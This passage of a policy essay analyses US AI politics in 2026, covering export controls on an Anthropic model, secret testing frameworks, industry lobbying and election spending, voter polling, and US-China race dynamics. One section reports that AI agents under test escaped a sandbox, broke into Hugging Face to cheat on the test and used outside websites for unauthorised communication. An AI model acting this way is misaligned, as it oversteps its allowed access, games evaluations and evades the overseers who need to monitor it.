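Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump White House, said he could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", as Zvi recorded in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. There were reasons to suspect lawfare. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was fighting this in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem, as Sacks had said it would. If the administration had simply wanted to hurt the company, it could have kept the controls in place for longer.

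Ball's essay, Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, puts some of the blame on Anthropic for releasing a powerful model in the middle of such a feud. On paper the company needed nobody's permission. In practice, Ball argues, every frontier developer now needs an explicit green light from the government. He wants Congress to pass a law that restrains officials as well as companies, much as the FDA has to give reasons for rejecting a drug and allow appeals. (Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, the week after the letter, as The Free Press reported.)

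Thierer objected more to the power itself than to the motive. He said Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" with its warnings, but called the shutdown a significant step towards central control over advanced computing. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* similarly complains that the administration increasingly treats AI as a weapon. Thierer and Neil Chilson also argue, in Saunders's summary in *AIPolitics 21*, that the precedent will outlast the controls because everyone now knows the government can force a model off the market. Their argument is about what the state should do, but the power it describes also counts against the idea that AI is beyond political control.

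The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that such controls could work for long. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, he warned that they could cripple American progress, and disclosed that he sits on an advisory board at Anthropic. As Saunders reports his argument, a rule that only Americans may use a model is unenforceable because a foreigner can hire a willing American or fake a credential. AI companies also depend on foreign researchers, and Chinese open models will keep improving whatever Washington does to Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls work by tracking physical goods, which have serial numbers and pass through places where inspectors can stop them.

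Cowen is probably right about a rule based on nationality. Anthropic could not sort its users and had to cut off all of them, which supports his view but also made the order more effective in the short run. When a model runs only on a company's own servers, the government can control access through the company. Cowen's objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have recalled GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released within a day of the shutdown, according to Saunders.

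### The encryption precedent

The government had tried to control software exports before. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), the first strong encryption program that ordinary people could easily use. It spread abroad, and the Justice Department investigated him for three years before dropping the case. To show how odd the rules were, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally carry across a border. In 1996, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled that source code is protected speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999.

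President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996, and in 2000 the department dropped most of the remaining restrictions. The government also gave up "key escrow", a plan to supply the public with strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's claim that key escrow would hold back the growth of American technology companies abroad. Trump gave a similar reason for cancelling the May signing, but he was worried about losing ground to China rather than losing foreign customers.

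Saunders takes the episode as a warning that the state can't suppress software for long. It fits open-weight models quite well, but there are several differences in the case of Fable:

- PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and each copy worked without its author. Fable's users never had a copy.
- Encryption is most useful when everybody has it, and banks and shops needed it to do business online. A model that can break into computer systems is most dangerous to everyone else when only a few people have it, so the government has a better case for restricting it.
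- No court has ruled that model weights are speech. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit does try a related argument, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects.

The government also kept its encryption controls for most of a decade after PGP came out. If a president could restrict the most capable AI models for even half as long, that could matter a great deal, because a few years is a long time in AI. The precedent suggests that executive controls weaken as they cost American companies money, but they may still have an effect while they last.

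### Voluntary rules after the letter

The 60-day deadline in the June order fell on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the framework had been finished on time, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, which outside observers had expected to read.

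On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", without clearly defining either term. Several officials reportedly share the review, instead of one agency running it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the company's own staff have limited access to it. If that is accurate, the condition is stricter than those in most proposals for mandatory testing, because companies get much of the benefit of a new model by using it themselves before release.

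Open-weight models appear to be left out of the White House testing framework, even though Washington worries a great deal about the Chinese ones. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), a coalition from both left and right called for the framework to be published, but the text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

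He has a point, since the companies that agreed in August had watched the government shut down Fable in June. A developer can legally refuse a review, but it now has to consider what officials might do if they find a problem after release. This threat makes the voluntary framework stronger than its written terms, but also less predictable, because the pressure a company feels depends on how well it gets on with the administration.

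The White House relied even more on promises in the autumn. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. On 3 December the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set a deadline of the end of 2026 for hiring the auditors and a target of 31 January 2027 for the board committees to meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

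Outside audits would be an advance on the voluntary testing of 2024, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission may provide some enforcement indirectly. It has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated breaking a public promise as deception. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and never did might therefore face a case under ordinary consumer law.

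A later president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, and could simply ignore the accord. The power behind the export-control letter will be harder to remove, because it comes from a statute that stays in force when presidents change. A court could narrow that power by ruling that using a model is not an export, or Congress could replace it with a fixed procedure, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks. Until a court or Congress acts, a president can send the same kind of letter to any American AI company.

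## Industry money, voters and AI incidents

Mancur Olson's theory suggests that a few rich companies will get their way as long as most people leave AI policy to them. In 2026 the AI industry spent more on politics than ever before, but voters also began to follow the issue, so the year is a good test of how much influence that spending can buy.

### Lobbying

Four years ago Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. Between July and September 2026, each spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. The companies use different accounting methods, so the exact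 total is unknown.

Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies together paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts all AI-related lobbying in 2025 at almost $130 million.

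These totals don't show how much the companies spent fighting safety rules. Anthropic's latest filing also covers children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centers' electricity. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the companies are asking for government support as much as trying to deter regulation (quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026).

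The sums are also tiny for companies of this size. Nvidia's record quarterly spending was about 36 cents for every $1 million of its market value. If Congress came close to passing a rule that threatened the industry's business, companies could easily spend a hundred times as much.

### Election money on both sides

Companies and their executives have put far more into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers launched it in August 2025 and modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies in both parties.

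Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. The table combines fundraising totals from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* with the results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

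| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules that replace state AI laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Best-known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Raised by the summer of 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
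| Candidates for Congress | Backed 48, of whom 41 won (two races still uncalled) | Backed 17, of whom 10 won |

So the side that wanted stricter rules spent more, which Olson's theory would not predict. But an AI company supplied about half of the money that Public First's nonprofit raised, so the spending is much better evidence of a divided industry than of an organised public. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. By April 2026 it had disclosed only Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

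The win rates do not show which side had more influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates who had hardly any record on AI and would have won their safe seats anyway. It is also unclear whether the money won support for its funders' positions. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

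Both networks spent mainly on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS. One of the exceptions was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

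Most big donors lost in 2026, so the results are weak evidence that AI money in particular had become a liability. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and Fairshake $166 million, and both gained little. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran.

Industry money is more effective where voters have no direct say. The executives who persuaded Trump to cancel the May signing of his AI order did not need to win an election, and neither does a company that only wants to block a bill in Congress. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, alluded to this after the midterms when he told advocates that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

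### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, as a member of the State Assembly. In 2025 he ran for an open seat in the US House of Representatives, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He was not close to being the frontrunner at the time (Weigel, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025), and the attack boosted his campaign. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

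Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million for him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had the support of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The race became the second most expensive House primary on record, according to *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (Washington Examiner).

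Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported that he led Bores by about four percentage points when news outlets called the race. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Bores lost even though his AI-funded supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so having more AI money does not guarantee a win. Defeating a candidate also does not necessarily defeat his policy, since the seat went to another supporter of the same law.

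The result does not show whether the $8 million made Bores lose. Observers already expected Lasher to win, and the attack brought Bores attention and a lot of money that he might not otherwise have had. Measuring the attack's effect would require knowing how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race. A Democratic primary in Manhattan is also weak evidence of how Republicans, or voters in a general election, would respond to the same advertisements.

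It also does not settle whether such campaigns scare other politicians. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores warned they would. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send other politicians a signal. If a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target, nobody else may ever know that the spending had an effect.

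Some evidence suggests that the threat from industry money is limited. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his primary while attacking AI super PAC money. But these politicians had already chosen to fight, so their wins are weak evidence about colleagues who kept quiet.

Leading the Future also hurt its own fundraising by campaigning against Bores. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

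### Companies that ask for regulation

The industry is divided over regulation, within companies as well as between them. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Bores, but in September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". He wanted Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Anthropic has endorsed state AI legislation in California, but *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta launched its own super PAC in 2025, partly to counter state regulation.

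Even Leading the Future says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The companies disagree mainly about how strict the rules should be and whether states may go further. Their broad agreement on having national rules makes some federal law more likely, but each company will try to write its own preferences into the details.

Critics suspect that large companies want rules because the rules would burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. The economist Bruce Yandle raised a similar concern in 1983, when he observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they had a moral objection to drinking and the bootleggers because the laws removed their legal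 competition for a day.

Supporters of the laws reply that California's law and the FRONTIER Act both exempt start-ups by reserving their main duties for large developers. A company that wanted to crush small competitors would be unlikely to ask for such a law.

That answers the complaint about start-ups better than the one about medium-sized rivals. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Lawmakers could reduce the gap by scaling duties to size, as the FRONTIER Act partly does by reserving the most demanding assessments for the largest developers.

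The suspicion is a good reason to read the details of any rule a company proposes, but a weak reason to think the rule can't pass, because a company with selfish motives can still help get a bill through Congress. A self-serving rule may also be good, since the companies that benefit from it have to follow it too.

### What voters say they want

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of US adults said the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This is better evidence than most polls provide because the question included a tradeoff. But the tradeoff was vague, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead.

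In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The majority included both Democrats and Republicans. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a government power to block models, so the poll does not show which measures voters would support.

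Voters have also cared more about other issues. Blue Rose Research, whose polling on AI's rapid rise was cited by Leicht's critic, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI still ranked only 29th, Rogelberg reported in June. Lobbyists have the most room to weaken a bill when an issue is popular but changes few votes, as can happen.

### The exit poll

By November, AI looked like a bigger issue. More than half of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues saw this as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to address AI policy.

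The result looks narrower in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin). In that article, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%, but the question was about data centers, not safety rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar result, but it isn't separate confirmation, because NBC, CBS and several other outlets share one survey by the research firm SSRS. The survey is large, with about 100,000 interviews planned, according to Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*.

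The exit poll is consistent with Blue Rose's low ranking of AI. Blue Rose compared AI with 38 other issues, while voters in the exit poll could call data centers a major factor alongside prices, corruption and democracy. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy came ahead of data centers. The surveys were also months apart, in a year when AI was becoming more important to voters.

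People who dislike data centers mostly give local reasons. In an August 2026 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having one in their community. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

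Opposition to data centers also reflects concerns beyond local complaints. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Two-thirds of voters in the exit poll expected more harm than good. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger disputes, including those over inequality and the power of technology billionaires. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks they also represent people's fear of losing their jobs.

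The poll is therefore weak evidence of a mandate for frontier safety rules. A politician could satisfy most of these voters by keeping data centers out of their towns and lowering their electricity bills, without asking OpenAI to report incidents. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures on the subject, including an outright ban on data-center construction in Ohio. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter" of AI development. Before the election he promised to stop issuing data-center permits, but he still lost.

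It is much stronger evidence that opposing the AI industry is politically safe. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money, much as Richard Wagner's objection to Olson would predict. Members who write a safety bill in 2027 will still have to decide for themselves what it contains, because voters have not expressed a clear view on audits or incident reports.

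### What changed after the events of 2026

John Kingdon thought that a crisis could open a window for policy. Several alarming events in 2026 might have done so, but work on a policy sometimes begins before the event it follows. Checking when that work began and whether the policy's backers cited the event can help show whether the event contributed to it.

In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The new testing agreements in May and Trump's June order followed. Mythos was probably the main cause of the order, whose tests measure the hacking ability that had worried Anthropic. No accident had happened, so a demonstration of what a model could do was enough for the White House to act, though Congress passed no legislation in response.

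The break-in at Hugging Face was a real accident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, in a sandbox (an isolated computer system) with some safeguards deliberately left off. The agent escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. Nobody identified the activity for days (Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed breaches by their own agents.

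OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the FRONTIER Act followed two days later. The bill's sponsors had published a draft in June, so the break-in cannot have caused the bill, but it gave them a much better argument. After Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings on the bill and said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the break-in when they introduced a bill to require "kill switches" that could shut models down quickly, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. They also cited the government's action against Claude in June.

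The break-in led more directly to investigations. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records about rogue AI activity. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and privacy. These inquiries can force companies to reveal what happened, but they do not create new safety duties.

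Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Hawley suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, but if the group wins, a court could restrain the company without any new law.

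People inside the industry also gave warnings in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that models were improving quickly while safety work was falling behind, and that their reasoning was getting harder to monitor. He argued that developers needed to find ways to cooperate and slow down. Lab leaders jointly called for the means to pace AI development, which is different from agreeing to slow down now. Separately, two researchers accused OpenAI and Anthropic of recklessness and warned that AI could kill everyone within ten years.

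In the same week as the researchers' warnings, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban is far stronger than an audit rule, but any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and Sanders had already proposed halting data-center construction that spring. The warnings may also have encouraged six companies to sign the White House accord on 29 September, but the Hugging Face investigation and the approaching election gave them reasons too, and nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

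Conditions for a moderate bill were better by October than in earlier years, because Congress had seen a serious AI incident, voters favoured regulation and the industry was divided. But Congress spent much of the time after July in recess or campaigning, so the fact that the FRONTIER Act had not received a vote by early December is weak evidence about whether politics can prevent regulation.

In November, House members from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer as co-chairs. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. The year's incidents very likely shaped that plan; Moran had already cited the Hugging Face break-in to support his own bill. The caucus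 also wants to write legislation, but it has no formal power to bring a bill to a vote, and its members are about 6% of the House.

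## Whether competition with China rules out rules at home

The new House caucus wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, but many people in Washington think it will have to choose between the two. When a Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached the top of a coding leaderboard in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The industry has promoted this argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war". The argument serves the companies' interests, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it wrong.

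### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 4 points and its rival loses 8. The loss is larger than the gain because a much stronger rival might threaten a country's independence. If both make the same choice, they stay level. But racing also makes a disaster more likely, such as losing control of an AI, and each country would lose 100 points in a disaster. If each country that races adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, then each decision to race loses both countries 1 point on average. The numbers are invented to show what the argument depends on. The American result comes first in each pair.

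| Each racer adds 1% risk | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −9, 3 |
| US races | 3, −9 | −2, −2 |

Here racing is best whatever the other country does. By racing, the United States gets 3 instead of 0 if China holds back, and −2 instead of −9 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back won't solve it, because each country does better by breaking the promise.

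Now suppose that each racer adds six percentage points of risk and nothing else changes.

| Each racer adds 6% risk | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −14, −2 |
| US races | −2, −14 | −12, −12 |

Racing alone now gets −2, which is worse than the 0 from both holding back, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back will do the same. But if the rival races, racing is still slightly better than holding back (−12 against −14). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Being able to check on the rival is very valuable in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if cheating also brings a penalty.

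With these payoffs, whatever the other country does, racing is best if each racer adds less than 4% risk and holding back is best above 8%. In between, each country does what it expects the other to do.

The value of winning matters as much as the risk of disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich from it, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country ended up with it. If a country gained only half a point by winning the AI race and lost two by losing it, a 1% risk of disaster would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But people who think AI is an ordinary technology usually expect smaller disasters too, which strengthens the case for racing.

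People who expect superintelligence have to treat both losing the race and an AI disaster as worse than they otherwise would, so for them whether to race depends on how the two compare. One Astral Codex Ten reader would prefer an AI controlled by the United States to one controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, and either to one controlled by nobody. But someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction would race at almost any level of risk if China were racing too.

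Each government also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If Washington put the risk at 6% and Beijing at 1%, Beijing would race, and Washington's best response would be to race as well. American fear of AI is therefore not enough to produce a mutual slowdown.

But the game leaves out an important option, which is for the leading country to slow down a little and stay ahead. A safety rule at home therefore affects the race only if it uses up a noticeable part of the lead.

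### What a safety rule costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He started with the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He figured a company might pay $25 million for similar work, a thousandth of his lowest figure for training GPT-6, $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He guessed that outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%.

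Alexander thought the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. If rules raised training costs by 2%, the advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. On his own conversion, that costs between three and six days. (If a factor of 10 is worth one to two years, a factor of 1.02 is worth just under 1% of that.)

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the direct cost of safety work understates how much it slows AI companies. Around 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 staff (2.5%) work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Safety work involves waiting for other people's approval, so every round of experiments takes longer. He also suspects that the young researchers whom AI companies compete to hire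 would dislike more compliance work.

Alexander answered in the comments that his 1% already included delay and complexity, so Krishnan was counting them twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider estimate of the extra cost, but said that friction limited speed rather than acting as a tax (Strange Loop Canon). Neither has measured the effect. Alexander's multiplier of ten is a guess from unnamed insiders. Krishnan offers no figure for AI companies, and Facebook's lawyers deal with much more than safety. One of Krishnan's readers made the more useful point that the leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. A law requiring this would slow those companies very little, but would also make them only a little safer.

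The estimate is less convincing for heavier rules. Another of Alexander's readers objected that to track chips, companies would have to redesign how they sell them and run data centers, which would cost far more than 1%. A third pointed out that some safety advocates want to cap the computing power used in a training run at the previous generation's level, which would become a greater burden as companies build more data centers.

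Krishnan also worries that rules are hard to remove, and gives aviation security after the September 11 attacks as an example. Alexander uses the same example to argue for modest rules now, because governments are likely to overreact just after a catastrophe. He adds that some safety rules could help America keep its lead. For example, SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Chinese spies are among the likely thieves.

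### Thirty days against a seven-month lead

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Epoch's newest figure puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average. Ahmed also mentions a nine-month gap, but that is a projection.

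Government testers get similar results. CAISI judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was growing. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap was roughly steady. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

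By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model's score only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. However, a small difference in scores can still represent months of work. The lead also depends on the task. In a hacking test on 41 software flaws, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

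Under the White House's voluntary framework, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before its first outside release. A full 30-day delay would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, or a quarter of a four-month lead. That delay is much longer than Alexander's three to six days, but it would still leave the United States ahead.

The delay builds up only if the review stops work on the next model. If the company's engineers keep training that model during the review, every release comes out a month later than it would have, but the releases are no further apart, so the lead falls from seven months to six and stays there. If work stops, the company loses another month with each release. With three releases a year it would lose 90 days a year, and if Chinese companies kept up their old pace, the seven-month lead would disappear in a little over two years.

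A company can usually keep training during a review. But companies increasingly use their newest model to help build the next one, so the White House framework's reported limits on internal use could slow development much more than a delay in release would. A voluntary arrangement by an administration opposed to slowing down might then reduce the US lead over China more than the disclosure and audit duties Congress has been debating.

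Some of the delay would also reach China, because Chinese developers can't use an American model's answers to train their own models until they have access to it. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected copying of this kind, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, says the model's gains came from its own design. Nobody outside these companies knows how much their progress depends on American models, so a month's delay in America may not delay China by a full month.

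### Slowing down without losing the lead

In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that people who expected China to jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he wanted to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said this was because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

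The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the company
- speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors
- limits on the general pace of frontier AI

The race argument hardly applies to the first three, but it does apply to the last two, since slowing development is their purpose.

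Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead. But he thinks safety researchers would benefit from "an extra year or two", and Epoch's estimate of the lead is only about seven months. Even if the United States used the whole lead, the rest of the time would have to come from a bigger lead or from an agreement with China. He is also not a neutral judge, since Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed its competitors.

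Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that a bigger lead would help. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could afford to slow down. No one had a clear answer. Each time the benchmarks show China behind, people turn to some other Chinese advantage, and Qian argues that these advantages matter less than they seem to:

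- Talent: of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it can't train frontier models with that power unless it has enough advanced chips.
- Data: Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

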